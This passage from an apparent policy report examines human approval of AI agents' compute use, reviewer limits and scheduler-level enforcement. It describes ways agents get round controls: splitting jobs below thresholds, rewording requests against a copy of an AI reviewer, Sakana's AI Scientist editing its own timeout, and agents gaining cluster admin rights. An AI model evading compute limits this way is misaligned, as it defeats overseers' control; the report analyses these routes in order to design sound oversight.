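When a request gets no reply, UT Austin's rule is that an operator's unavailability never counts as permission. Similarly, GitLab gives the agent no tools if the service that looks up the rules keeps failing. But a tool with no rule at any level defaults to Always Allow, according to GitLab's documentation.

If a reviewer doesn't answer a request, it should count as refused, because silence is not evidence about the job. The reviewer may be asleep or overloaded, or may never have received the request. If silence counted as approval, an agent could obtain compute by asking while the reviewers were asleep, or by sending more requests than they could read. A rule that approves any request left unanswered for 24 hours requires the agent to give a day's notice rather than get permission.

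The company can reduce the delay while keeping the rule. It can let the agent continue with work below the threshold and pass an unanswered request to another reviewer after a few hours. For emergencies, UT Austin allows a "break-glass" override, with stronger identity checks, more logging and a review afterwards. A job that reaches its maximum while nobody is available can save the partly trained model before it stops, so that little work is lost if approval comes late.

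A refusal raises a different problem, because the agent may keep trying. In GitLab's system, an agent may stop or try an alternative after the user rejects its action. Pistillo and colleagues note that agents can and do keep searching for workarounds at machine speed when a monitor blocks a single action. For compute, an obvious workaround is to split the job into pieces below the threshold, and whether this works depends on how the company counts use. Podala Narasimha proposes a circuit breaker that stops the agent after repeated denials and hands the matter to a person. Explaining a refusal to the agent also helps, since an honest agent can then fix the request instead of guessing.

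### Partial grants and second approvers

A reviewer who is unsure about the data experiment could grant 1,500 GPU-hours, enough for about 30% of the tokens, and ask to see the results before granting the rest. This makes sense if the reviewer doubts that the experiment is worth its cost or that it will work, because early results often show whether a run is worth finishing. It helps much less if the reviewer doubts the experiment's purpose, because 1,500 GPU-hours is enough to fine-tune a large model about 35 times, at the 42 GPU-hours used in the earlier example. If partial grants become a habit and reviewers usually allow half of what agents ask for, the people who configure the agents will have them ask for double.

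A second approver makes sense when a mistake would be hard to undo. UT Austin reserves two-person approval for irreversible or destructive actions, such as deleting data, and has one person approve consequential actions such as sending emails or releasing software. Podala Narasimha also varies the rule by environment. An action that changes a system runs automatically in development, triggers a notification in staging (a rehearsal copy of the live system) and needs approval in production. Deletions need approval in development and staging, and agents may not perform them in production.

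A 5,000 GPU-hour run that trains a small model on public text in an isolated project needs only one approver. A run that continues training a model the company uses to monitor its agents should probably have two approvers, even at 50 GPU-hours. PegasusAI Studio has only one approver, the user whose agent made the request. That person knows the work best but also wants the result. For risky jobs, at least one approver should have no stake in the experiment, and neither should assume that the other has read the code.

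### How much people can review

All of this depends on people having time to read the requests. The best public figures come from Anthropic, though they describe monitoring and working sessions with Claude, not requests for compute. As noted earlier, people review about 50 transcripts each week out of roughly 100,000 flagged, and Claude sessions spend 80% of their time waiting for human input. Pistillo and colleagues take the review figures from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report and the waiting time from its October 2026 report on employment.

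People review fifty transcripts a week, or ten per working day. That is one flag in 2,000, and people see them only after AI systems have filtered and summarised the flags. At that rate, a burst of 5,000 flags would take 100 weeks to clear, although Pistillo and colleagues expect that a company could speed up in an emergency. They also cite Anthropic's statement that reviews almost always happen within a week. That delay may be acceptable for reviewing what an agent has already done, but a 50-hour job that had to wait a week for approval would take more than four times as long from request to result.

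An agent generates no text while it waits for permission, and if it asks before the scheduler reserves any chips, other people can use them. But waiting delays the work. If every answer came instantly, the same sessions could finish in a fifth of the time, which gives a company in a hurry a strong reason to have its agents ask less often. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. In 2025, Anthropic found that the number of actions its coding agent, Claude Code, took between human inputs had risen from about 10 to about 20 in six months.

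A rule that requires permission only for large jobs would add little to this waiting, because most of what agents do uses little compute. That is an advantage over rules that make agents ask about every command.

### Habitual approval

People who get too many requests stop reading them. In Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, a journalist describes this happening while testing Claude Code. The agent asked for permission before running potentially harmful commands, and the journalist often didn't understand what it was asking to do or why. Repeatedly approving commands soon became annoying, so the journalist gave it blanket permission for many common ones.

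This is one person's experience, but it is easy to believe. The writer concludes that approving each step is a poor form of control, and that it is better to give an agent access only to what it needs, let it work, and judge the result. This is convincing for ordinary commands, since little can go wrong inside a well-built sandbox. It is less convincing for a large training run, which takes as many chips inside a sandbox as outside and can still produce a dangerous model. The experience is a good argument for having AI systems ask permission rarely, and only about things that matter.

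Even with fewer requests to review, people may not judge them independently. Pistillo and colleagues, citing the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, say that people with formal authority tend to approve what their subordinates propose, because the subordinates prepare the options. They also cite a recent trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secret instructions to favour. They don't say how often people would have chosen that option anyway, so it is unclear how much the agents influenced the choice. Still, an agent that requests compute is in the same position as those subordinates, because it chooses the experiment, writes the justification and calculates the estimate.

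Ordinary records make it hard to tell whether a reviewer is paying attention. If 99% of requests are reasonable, a careful reviewer and one who approves everything will have almost the same approval rate. Pistillo and colleagues therefore suggest planting flawed proposals and measuring how many the reviewers override. American airport security already tests screeners by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their live X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories must process test samples whose correct results they don't know.

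A company could test its reviewers by planting a compute request whose code trains a different model from the one described. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that such tests probably overstate how much reviewers catch, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. Even so, a reviewer who approves most of the planted requests is clearly not reading them.

### Reviewers who cannot judge the work

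A reviewer can pay attention and still not understand the request. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) looked for signs of declining human review in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. They compared pull requests (proposed code changes) from early 2024 with those from the months up to June 2026. The median increase in the amount of code that regular contributors submitted was 183%. Among changes with no sign of AI use, the share that got a human review stayed at about 80%, but reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the early-2024 rate. For changes with traceable AI use, comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of that rate.

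Reviewers were apparently approving code no less often than before, but examining it less closely. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, since AI tools may now catch small errors that people used to point out. Open-source projects also differ from work inside an AI company. However, Bodkin and colleagues also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more and describes his colleagues' growing dependence on models.

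In the proposed comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of research, study it, and question the people responsible for it at short notice, perhaps for 90 minutes. These people can use AI tools to find and display material but not to produce answers. For every important aspect of the research, at least one of them must be able to explain how it works and why they made the choices they did. They don't have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, because often nobody in the field can.

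If a team fails an audit, the company has to pause every release that depends on the work until the team has fixed the gap. A team that fails repeatedly can lose its authority to release anything. Teams can appeal, and a failed audit should not affect anyone's performance review.

Auditors can find a widespread problem with a fairly small sample. If the people responsible do not understand a fraction *f* of the work, the chance that *n* random audits include at least one such failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. A 99% chance of finding one takes 17 audits when *f* is 25% and 90 audits when *f* is 5%.

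Bodkin and colleagues designed these audits for the people who direct research, but a company could use the same method to audit the people who approve compute. Auditors would pick 17 approved requests each quarter and ask each reviewer what the job was for, why it needed so much compute, and what the reviewer checked before agreeing. The GPU-hours would already be spent by then, but the audit might improve later decisions. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable checked more and relied less on automation.

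No AI company has tried comprehension audits yet, and Bodkin and colleagues discuss several ways they could fail. Staff could cram for the meeting, and auditors who depend on the company for money or access could pass weak work. Short notice and an independent review board are reasonable answers to these problems. Competitive pressure is harder to address, because a company that is falling behind can lower the pass mark. Bodkin and colleagues rely partly on independent auditors and transparency to prevent this, but they consider outside mandates that bind competing companies the strongest protection. An audit also doesn't test whether reviewers are willing to refuse a job. A reviewer may understand that a job is a bad idea and still approve it because a senior colleague wants it.

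### Letting another AI system decide

If people are too slow, a company could have another AI system approve or deny the requests. Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's auto-review already do something similar for coding agents. They use AI systems to check an agent's actions so that it can continue without waiting for a person.

There is a good case for having AI review compute requests too. An AI reviewer could answer at any hour, read the whole script and recalculate every estimate each time, and would treat the fortieth request of the day like the first. It is also easier to test than a human reviewer. Apollo Research has planted failures in real agent records to see what auto mode and auto-review miss, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers who come after such monitors. AI reviewers make mistakes, but the alternative is human reviewers who are often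 tired and sometimes don't understand the code.

The main objection to an AI reviewer is that it may not be independent of the agent asking permission. It may share the agent's blind spots, particularly if both run on the same model. The agent might then test its request on a copy of the reviewer and reword it until it passes, which is much harder to do with a person. Automated reviewers also block only what someone has defined as risky. Pistillo and colleagues note that users can change those definitions, and that companies themselves warn against treating such classifiers as a guarantee of security.

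The scope of the reviewer's authority also matters. Pistillo and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent with authority over research decisions could spend compute on improving its own hacking skills, or approve safety experiments that waste resources. If an AI system approves the compute that other AI systems use to train their successors, humans may no longer make any of the decisions in the process, an outcome the Beijing red line was meant to rule out.

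Bodkin and colleagues conclude that AI review is no substitute for human understanding until someone shows that it is adequate. That is a sensible default for the largest jobs, where a wrong approval could do lasting harm. It is too demanding for a routine 1,500 GPU-hour experiment, because nobody has shown that human review is adequate either.

A middle course is to let an AI system screen requests and leave approval to a person. The system can return incomplete requests, compare the code with the stated purpose, check the arithmetic and refuse obvious violations. The company loses some time if the system wrongly refuses a request, but a person may still catch any request it wrongly lets through.

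The danger is that the person approves a request after reading only the system's summary. Anthropic's review of flagged transcripts combines AI filtering and summaries with a human reader, and Pistillo and colleagues quote the company's admission that it did not extensively evaluate the summarising and human review steps. A company that screens compute requests could have reviewers form a view before they see the system's verdict. It could also send them a few unmarked requests that the system has refused, to test whether they notice the problem themselves.

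Some companies will want to let the AI system approve requests up to, say, 10,000 GPU-hours. This amounts to raising the threshold for human approval to 10,000 GPU-hours and adding an automatic filter below it, so the company should have reasons that would justify the higher threshold. Thareja and colleagues suggest that evidence of reliability could be one. They distinguish three levels of autonomy: "assist", where the agent only proposes changes; "approve", where it acts but must ask before certain actions; and "autopilot", where it never asks. PegasusAI Studio uses "approve" by default, and its developers want evidence that agents can perform an action reliably without human correction before they move that action to "autopilot". The software records whether a scientist asked the assistant for help after a failed run and whether the next attempt worked. It also asks the scientist whether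 the assistant's suggestion fixed the problem, but when the paper appeared, the developers had not yet collected any answers for evaluation.

Companies may also decide to require human approval for some decisions, however reliable their agents become. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic is considering this for certain decisions as agents take on more of its research, but has not said which ones. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to publish a list of such decisions, which could include large training runs, and to disclose every case in which an agent made one without human approval.

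## How compute use is counted and limits are enforced

Software has to detect when an agent is about to pass the threshold, then hold the job until a person or an AI system has reviewed the request. A company can put this software at several points between the agent's text and the chips. Different information is available at each point, so what a limit can stop depends on where the software sits.

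### Where to put the limit

| Place | Information available | What a limit there can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own software | Tool calls, tokens, the task | The agent's next step | Jobs already running, and anything the agent starts by another route |
| The gateway to the model | Tokens and their price | The agent's next call to the model | Training runs on the cluster |
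| The cluster scheduler | Each job's chips, running time and account | A job, before or after it starts | Jobs on other clusters, and the purpose of any job |
| The cloud account | Rented machines and their price | New rentals | The company's own chips, and use that is not yet on the bill |
| The chip | Instructions and memory traffic on that chip | The speed of the work | The account, the task and all other chips |

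The agent's own software, which passes text to the model and carries out its tool calls, is the easiest place to enforce a limit. A programmer can add a counter in an afternoon, and the software already records which sub-agents belong to which task. However, the agent may be able to edit the counter or start a job through a program that doesn't use it. Podala Narasimha therefore designs every control assuming that an attacker fully controls the agent. In this design, the agent has no network connection to the software that manages the cluster and can act only through a gateway, which checks the agent's identity and the details of each action. The gateway also keeps budgets for each agent and each session, covering tokens, money, tool calls and the number of changes within a period.

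Commercial gateways mostly count model use. Cloudflare (2026), an internet infrastructure company, added spending limits to its gateway in June. The gateway calculates the price of each request, adds it to a running total, and by default blocks further requests once the total reaches the limit. Customers can set limits by model, user, team or application, and by day, week or month.

This would work well for a task like OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project, where the agents' own tokens used a lot of compute. It would do little to limit the data experiment, because the gateway would count the agent's tokens but not the 4,100 GPU-hours its training run used. Cloudflare also lets customers switch to a cheaper model at the limit instead of blocking requests. That saves money, but the agent can keep launching training runs, with a worse model making the decisions.

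For experiments, the scheduler is usually the best place to count compute use and enforce limits. Every job on the cluster goes through it, and it has the GPU count and running time needed to calculate each job's GPU-hours.

### Charging for a job before it starts

A scheduler can keep an agent within its budget by charging each job in advance for the most it could use. This is a reservation, and it works as follows:

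1. The agent submits a job with a number of chips and a maximum running time.
2. The scheduler multiplies the two to get the maximum GPU-hours.
3. It adds this to the GPU-hours the agent has already used and those its running jobs have reserved.
4. If the sum is within the budget, the job can start. If not, the scheduler holds the job, and the agent has to ask for approval.
5. When the job ends, the scheduler charges the actual use and returns the rest to the budget.

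Suppose an agent with a budget of 1,000 GPU-hours has used 400 and has another 200 reserved for a running job. It now submits a job that needs 16 chips for up to 30 hours, or 480 GPU-hours. That would bring the total to 1,080, so the scheduler holds the job. With a maximum of 24 hours, the job would reserve 384 GPU-hours, for a total of 984, and could start. If it then finished in 15 hours, it would have used 240 GPU-hours, and the remaining 144 would go back to the budget.

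The scheduler must also stop a job that reaches its maximum time. Otherwise an agent could estimate an hour and run for a week. This rule gives the agent a reason to estimate accurately, since a low estimate leaves its run unfinished and a high one ties up budget it doesn't need.

Slurm, a scheduler that many research clusters use, can do most of this counting and enforcement. *Resource Limits*, from Slurm's developer SchedMD, describes a setting called GrpTRESMins that limits the total minutes of a resource that an account and all the accounts below it may use. To set a limit of 1,000 GPU-hours, an administrator would enter 60,000 GPU-minutes. With the "safe" option on, Slurm starts a job only if it can finish within the limit.

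Without that option, Slurm starts any job while the account is below its limit, and kills the account's running GPU jobs once the account reaches the limit. An agent that had used 999 GPU-hours could start the 5,000 GPU-hour job on 100 chips. Slurm would kill that job 36 seconds later, along with any other GPU jobs running under the same limit.

Slurm was designed for fair sharing, and some of its defaults don't suit an approval requirement. It doesn't enforce these limits until an administrator turns enforcement on, and GrpTRESMins works only with a particular priority plugin. Slurm also reduces recorded use over time, so that a group that used a lot last month gets another turn. If the record halves every week, an agent at its limit of 1,000 GPU-hours can go on using about 100 a day, or roughly 3,000 a month, without anyone's approval.

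SchedMD's *Quality of Service (QOS)* describes a setting called NoDecay, which keeps a budget used up until an administrator raises the limit or resets the count. This fits an approval requirement well. When a reviewer grants 5,000 GPU-hours, the approval software can raise the limit by that amount, and Slurm will enforce the new limit.

If a limit covers only one model of GPU, Slurm doesn't apply it to jobs that request a GPU without naming the model. SchedMD calls this a design limitation and recommends a check that rejects such requests. An administrator can avoid the problem by limiting all GPUs together, but then an hour on an A100 counts the same as an hour on an H100, which is about three times as fast. Slurm can correct for this with a usage factor that counts each H100 hour as three. Jobs with a factor of zero don't count toward the limit, so agents shouldn't have access to a class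 of jobs with that setting.

The order in which Slurm applies its limits also matters. In one of SchedMD's examples, a user with a limit of 4 running jobs can run 20, because a limit set for that part of the cluster overrides it. The limit on total GPU-minutes follows stricter rules, but Slurm has so many settings that an administrator would be wise to give a test account 1 GPU-hour and check that it can't use 2.

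A job that exceeds a limit usually stays in the queue. *Limits enforced by the Slurm Scheduler*, the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory's guide for users of its clusters, explains that the queue listing shows why the job is waiting. Holding the job suits an approval process, because the job can start as soon as the reviewer agrees. But an agent that doesn't read the reason may wait for days without asking anyone. Slurm can instead reject an oversized job at submission, so the agent finds out immediately.

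### Chips in use and chip-hours used

Many companies run AI jobs on Kubernetes. As Kubernetes' *Resource Quotas* explains, an administrator can limit the total number of GPUs that programs in one namespace, such as a team's area of the cluster, request at the same time. If the quota is four, Kubernetes refuses a request that would bring the total to five. This standard quota doesn't limit how long the GPUs run, so four GPUs can use 2,880 GPU-hours in 30 days, or about 35,000 in a year, without exceeding it.

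Kueue, an add-on that manages job queues on Kubernetes, also doesn't limit total use over time. Its *Cluster Queue* defines a quota as the amount of a resource available at a specific time. Red Hat offers a version that considers past use, but only to decide whose job should go first.

A company can add a cumulative budget to Kueue without rewriting it. According to Kueue's *Admission*, a job starts only after Kueue has reserved quota for it and every admission check has passed, and a company can write its own checks. Such a check could look up how many GPU-hours the task has used and hold the job until a reviewer approves it. A Kueue design document also sets the goal of letting the outside software that runs these checks stop a job that Kueue has already admitted.

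Kueue reserves the quota before it runs the checks, so other jobs can't use that quota while a job waits for a reviewer. If a job for 100 chips waits a day, up to 2,400 GPU-hours go to waste. It is better to get the reviewer's decision before the job enters the queue and use the check only to confirm it.

### Limits that depend on the bill

Some companies have no scheduler limit and rely on the cloud provider's bill, which arrives after the compute has been used. By then, an agent can have exceeded its threshold by the number of chips multiplied by the delay. For example, an agent running on 500 chips would reach a threshold of 1,000 GPU-hours after two hours. With a six-hour delay, it would have used 4,000 GPU-hours by the time the company found out, which is 3,000 over the threshold.

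The delay can be longer. Charges for Cursor, an AI coding tool, appeared hours or days after use, according to ITPro's *Developer accidentally spends company's entire Cursor budget in one sitting*. With a two-day delay, 500 chips would overshoot the limit by 24,000 GPU-hours.

Someone also has to read the cloud bill and understand it. TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* quotes Jyotika Singh, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, who points out that security teams rarely watch cloud bills and finance departments rarely look at how agents work. An accountant may see that GPU spending has doubled and assume that research is going well.

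If a company can't shorten the billing delay, it can limit the number of chips. An agent limited to 50 chips at once can use at most 300 GPU-hours during a six-hour delay, so the company can keep total use within 1,000 GPU-hours by stopping the agent when billed use reaches 700. A Kubernetes quota works well for this because it limits how fast an agent can use GPU-hours, even though it can't count them.

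The bill is more useful as a check on the other records. If the provider charged for 50,000 GPU-hours and the scheduler recorded 42,000, someone should find out what used the other 8,000.

### Forty sub-agents under one threshold

A limit must also specify whether GPU-hours are counted per job, agent, task, person or period. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 GPU-hours and an agent starts 40 sub-agents to test 40 mixtures of training data. If each sub-agent runs one job of 300 GPU-hours, the task uses 12,000 GPU-hours, which is over the threshold if use is counted per task but not if it is counted per job.

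| The threshold applies to | GPU-hours counted together | When an agent has to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Each job | 300 | Never |
| Each agent, with sub-agents counted separately | 300 | Never |
| The task, including all sub-agents | 12,000 | At the fourth job |
| The researcher, who has already used 500 on another task | 12,500 | At the second job |
| The task, with a new budget every week | Up to 12,000 a week | At the fourth job in any week, or never if the agents run three a week |

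If an agent splits a task into jobs that each stay under the threshold, a rule that counts each job separately never applies, even if the whole task uses twelve times the threshold. The agent need not be hiding anything, because splitting a search into equal parts is a sensible way to run it. Schedulers also normally treat jobs as separate. According to SchedMD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Slurm by default treats a batch job submitted from inside another batch job as a new job with its own number. The count toward a per-job limit therefore restarts at zero with each new job.

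Under a cumulative budget for the task, the first three jobs count as 900 GPU-hours. The fourth would bring the total to 1,200, which is over the limit, so the agent has to ask before starting it. By then the reviewer can see results from up to three mixtures and decide whether the other 37 are worth testing.

This works only if reservations count against the budget. If all 40 sub-agents submit their jobs in the same minute and the software counts only finished jobs, the total is zero each time and all 40 start. With reservations, three start and 37 wait. The sub-agents should also set realistic time limits. If each requests 50% more time to be safe, each job reserves 450 GPU-hours, and the agent has to ask permission at the third job.

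The less compute the reviewer grants at a time, the more often the agent has to ask. If the reviewer approves the remaining 11,100 GPU-hours, one request is enough. If each approval adds another 1,000, the agent needs 11 requests. If each approval covers a single job, it needs 37, and the reviewer will probably read the later ones less carefully.

The task seems the best main unit for counting compute, because it has a purpose that a reviewer can judge. But a task such as "improve our training data" could stay open for a year, and a researcher could have twenty small tasks that each stay just below the threshold. A monthly limit for each researcher would cover both cases. Forcepoint also recommends setting budgets at several levels, such as access keys, users and teams. Slurm can combine limits in this way, so a stricter group limit on an account still applies when a user's own limit is looser.

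The company also needs a rule for when a new task begins. If an agent can open new tasks, it gets another 1,000 GPU-hours with each one, so only people should open tasks. The software that starts a sub-agent should automatically copy the task's number to it.

### Shared accounts, long jobs and rented machines

A system can add up a task's compute only if its records identify the task. Cloudflare describes companies where all the engineers share one key for AI models. Finance can't tell from the invoice whether the money went to the machine-learning team, an intern or an automated job that ran all weekend. A cluster has the same problem if a hundred agents submit jobs through one service account, which belongs to software instead of a person. To give each agent 1,000 GPU-hours, the account needs a limit of 100,000, and a single agent could use all of it.

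Labels on jobs are a partial solution. Cloudflare's ordinary spending limits can use labels such as user or team, but the gateway accepts whatever labels the application sends without checking them, so a mislabelled request counts toward someone else's budget. Cloudflare was testing a version that gets the user's identity from the login system and gives each agent its own named credential. Podala Narasimha proposes that an agent's credential should name both the agent and the person it works for.

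It is harder to reserve compute in advance for long-running jobs. A training run has a maximum time, but a server that answers requests may have no planned end, so its maximum compute use can't be calculated by multiplying chips by time. Kubernetes lets an administrator set separate quotas for programs with and without a deadline. The company could require every program an agent runs to have a deadline, so that each job has a maximum that the company can reserve.

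If a company lowers an agent's compute limit, jobs that are already running usually continue until they finish or reach any deadline they have. Kubernetes doesn't apply changed quotas to running programs, and Slurm doesn't cancel running jobs when an administrator lowers a limit. To withdraw an approval, the company therefore needs a separate command to stop the job. In Slurm, an administrator can also delete the link between the user and the account, which cancels all of the user's jobs under that account at once.

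A company can also divide a long job into parts so that the scheduler checks at each restart that the approval is still valid. The 5,000 GPU-hour job, which runs for 50 hours on 100 chips, could stop every 24 hours, save the partly trained model and submit the next part. The parts should count toward one total, because otherwise a large job could avoid the limit by being split into small ones, which the cumulative budget is meant to prevent.

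An agent may also use machines outside the company, which the company's scheduler does not track. Some of this use is legitimate, for example when a researcher gives an agent access to a cloud provider because the company's cluster is full. The company can then allow rentals only through its own cloud account, with a quota of zero until someone approves more, and count the rented hours against the task's budget. If the provider reports only a price, the company can convert it to GPU-hours. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, a $10,000 bill equals 4,000 GPU-hours.

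Restricting network access is the best protection against rentals the company doesn't know about. Podala Narasimha's design blocks all outgoing connections except those to a short list of addresses, so an agent can't reach a cloud provider that isn't on the list. OX Security, the company behind the Cursor finding, and Forcepoint also warn that someone who steals a company's key can run their own work on the company's account. A separate budget for each key limits the loss and makes the unexplained use easier to find.

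### Who can change the limit

Accurate counting doesn't help if the agent can raise its own limit. An early example is the AI Scientist, a system the Japanese company Sakana AI presented in 2024 that came up with research ideas, wrote and ran code for experiments, and wrote papers about the results. Sakana AI reported that the system sometimes modified and launched its own execution script. In the company's account, as Slashdot quotes it, in one run the system edited its code so that the script kept restarting itself. In another case, the experiments reached the time limit, and instead of making the code faster, the system "simply tried to modify its own code to extend the timeout period."

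The change was probably less sinister than it sounds. Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* quotes Jimmy Koppel, who had looked closely at the system. He points out that its coding tool shows a language model an error message and prompts it for a fix. If the error is that time ran out, allowing more time is an obvious fix. In Sakana's published code, the limit that actually stops an experiment also appears to be in a separate program that the system doesn't edit, so the change may not have gained it any time.

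Koppel's explanation is a good reason not to infer a desire for resources, but it strengthens the case for a separate limit. An agent can remove a limit without a bad motive if the limit gets in the way of its task and it has permission to edit the file. The remedy is to keep the limit in software that the agent can't write to, as the published code seems to do.

In 2025, a developer at the security company OX Security accidentally used up the firm's monthly Cursor budget within hours. He then found that he could raise the whole organisation's limit to over $1 million, although he wasn't an administrator. The administrator got no notification. ITPro adds that Cursor's documentation said "admins can increase the limit", which most customers would take to mean that only administrators could.

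OX Security also showed that a malicious link could lead Cursor's AI to change the setting on a user's behalf. An agent working under a person's account generally has that person's permissions, so if an employee can raise a limit, their agent may be able to as well.

OX Security told Cursor about the problem on 3 December and had received no reply when it published its findings. Cursor doesn't appear to have announced a fix since, though it may have made one unannounced. OX Security found that ordinary users of Anthropic's Claude Code could neither view nor change spending limits, which shows that the problem is avoidable. The firm also criticised Amazon's Bedrock service for having no spending cap by default. Amazon replied that this was not a security issue, since customers can set quotas and budgets and decide who may change them. That answer is reasonable for customers who have set these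 controls, but it leaves companies that never opened the settings without a limit.

Under an approval requirement, the account that submits jobs should not be able to change limits, create accounts or record approvals. Kubernetes' documentation similarly advises administrators to restrict who can edit or delete a quota. Every change to a limit should also trigger an alert to someone other than the person who made it. In the Cursor case, such an alert would have told the administrator about the new limit the same day.

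These measures can still fail if someone gains administrator rights by another route, as OpenAI's agents did on a cloud cluster in July 2026. An agent with those rights could change the scheduler's limits and delete the record of the change. One protection is to copy every job record to a separate system that the cluster's administrators can't alter, and compare the two sets of records every day.

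### Slowing down the chip

An agent with enough access to a machine may be able to change limits set in software. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a control in the chip itself, where no program can reach it, that would slow AI work down on command. A company can already switch a chip off, but this also stops everyone else's work on it, so people may hesitate to do so when they only suspect a problem.

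The design takes advantage of how much AI models depend on memory. A GPU can calculate faster than it can fetch numbers from its main memory, so it keeps copies of the numbers it needs in the L2 cache, a faster memory on the chip. The GPU also has small shared memories close to its processing cores. The proposed circuits can make less of the cache available, delay each request to it, limit how often it responds, or limit how many parts of the shared memories the cores can use at once.

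Different controls slow different parts of a language model's work. When a model reads a prompt, it processes many tokens together and repeatedly reuses data in the cache. Cutting the available cache to an eighth slowed reading by 80% and writing by 3%. When a model writes, it produces one token at a time and spends much of its time waiting for data. Making cache delays eight times as long slowed writing by 80% and reading by 3%. Six programs unrelated to language models slowed much less under most of the controls, although one of them also depended heavily on the small shared memories.

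The controls take effect quickly. The slowest took about 80,000 clock cycles, or 57 microseconds at the A100's clock speed. The paper gives 50 milliseconds, which appears to be an error.

All of these results come from a simulation of an A100, because no chip with the circuits exists. Ma and colleagues tested only calculations that models perform when they read and write text, not training. A smaller cache would probably slow training too, because training also multiplies large matrices. This needs testing, since most of an experiment's compute goes to training.

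A chip maker would have to include the circuits in a new design, and companies would have to buy the new chips. Each control adds only about 10,000 one-bit storage cells, so cost shouldn't be a serious obstacle. Deciding who may trigger the slowdown, and on what evidence, is harder. Ma and colleagues leave the detection of misbehaviour to others, but they suggest that a trusted authority could send the command with a cryptographic signature that the chip can check. Customers may object to someone else being able to slow their chips by 80%.

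Slowing chips down also doesn't limit the total compute a task uses, because a chip has no record of which task it is working on or how many other chips are working on the same one. At a fifth of the speed, the 5,000 GPU-hour job would need 25,000 GPU-hours, but an agent that could get 500 chips instead of 100 would still finish in 50 hours. To prevent this, the scheduler would have to refuse the extra chips.

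If the number of chips is fixed, though, slowing a run would give people more time to review it. In the OpenAI incident where a run continued for two and a half hours after a person began reviewing it, an 80% slowdown from the start of the review would have limited the agent to about half an hour's work at normal speed.

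## How to choose the threshold

The 1,000 GPU-hour limit in the example rule is arbitrary. To set a better one, a company has to decide what form the limit should take and then choose a number it can justify.

### Forms of threshold

A threshold can be absolute, such as 1,000 GPU-hours, or relative, such as 0.1% of the company's weekly compute, which is 1,680 GPU-hours on a cluster of 10,000 chips and 16,800 on a cluster of 100,000. A relative threshold suits fair sharing, because a job of a given size interferes less with other people's work on a bigger cluster. It makes little sense for safety, because retraining a model to ignore its instructions takes as many GPU-hours at a large company as at a small one.

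A company can limit total use, the number of chips in use at once, or both. Limiting only the number of chips, as the Kubernetes quota does, lets total use grow indefinitely. If only total use is limited, an agent can take 1,000 chips for 50 minutes, which uses only 833 GPU-hours but makes everyone else on a small cluster wait. *Scientist World* (2026) describes Nexus, a program that sits between research agents and a cluster. Each attempt to reproduce a paper gets its own project, with limits on total GPU-hours, simultaneous use, the kinds of hardware, and how long a single job may run. Nexus rejects requests that exceed the remaining budget or the limit on simultaneous use, but a company could send them to a reviewer instead.

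A policy can also set several thresholds. An agent might act alone up to 1,000 GPU-hours, need one reviewer's approval up to 50,000, and need the head of research's approval above that. The head of research then doesn't have to review experiments that use only 1,100 GPU-hours, but each extra threshold is another one that an agent can stay just below.

A company may want a lower threshold for training than for inference, say 100 GPU-hours instead of 1,000, because training can leave behind a changed model that people or AI systems can use later. The two are hard to tell apart because the agent describes its own job, and reinforcement learning alternates between running a model and adjusting it. A cautious default is to apply the training threshold to every job that has permission to save a model.

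Exceeding the threshold should be only one of the reasons an AI system asks permission. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula in which an agent refers a decision to a person if its chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds the agent's autonomous spending limit. An irreversible action therefore goes to a person even if its cost is under the limit. The formula doesn't give a value for the spending limit, so the company has to choose one.

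### A number from the cost of review

Reviews cost money, so one way to choose the threshold is to find the size at which a review pays for itself. This takes five quantities:

- *c*, the GPU-hours requested
- *p*, the chance that the request is unwanted, meaning that the company would refuse it if it knew everything about the job
- *d*, the chance that a reviewer catches an unwanted request
- *k*, the loss per GPU-hour if an unwanted job runs
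- *r*, the cost of the review, including the delay

Without a review, the expected loss is *p* × *k* × *c*. A review prevents a fraction *d* of that, so it pays when

*p* × *d* × *k* × *c* > *r*.

The threshold *T* is the size at which the two sides are equal:

*T* = *r* / (*p* × *d* × *k*).

These numbers are invented for illustration. A review costs $150, with $100 for half an hour of a senior engineer's time and $50 for the delay. One request in 100 is unwanted, reviewers catch 60% of those, and the loss per GPU-hour, *k*, is the $2.50 rental price. Then *T* = 150 / (0.01 × 0.6 × 2.50) = 10,000 GPU-hours, or $25,000 of chip time. If an unwanted job does harm worth ten times its compute, *k* is $25 and the threshold falls to 1,000 GPU-hours.

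Waiting for approval may cost less than it seems, because jobs sometimes have to wait for GPUs anyway. In *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), a study of jobs on a GPU cluster, even jobs that needed only one GPU sometimes waited several days for it. If a reviewer reads the request during that wait, the review adds no delay. If *r* is $100, the threshold in the first example falls to about 6,700 GPU-hours.

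However, the formula overstates the value of review because it leaves out good requests that reviewers wrongly refuse. Including them can reverse the result. Suppose the results of a good job are worth $2.50 per GPU-hour more than the chips cost. If reviewers refuse one good request in 100 and the work never happens, the company loses about 2.5 cents for every GPU-hour requested. Catching unwanted jobs saves only 1.5 cents per GPU-hour, so reviewing would lose money at any job size. The loss is smaller if the agent can explain its request and ask again, as it usually can.

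### Rare and severe harm

For ordinary waste, a company can estimate *p* and *k* from its own records. It can ask researchers which of last month's jobs they regret and look up what those jobs cost. Severe harm is much harder to put into the formula, partly because it doesn't grow steadily with compute. If an unwanted job does a fixed amount of damage *H* on top of the compute it wastes, the threshold becomes

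*T* = (*r* / (*p* × *d*) − *H*) / *k*.

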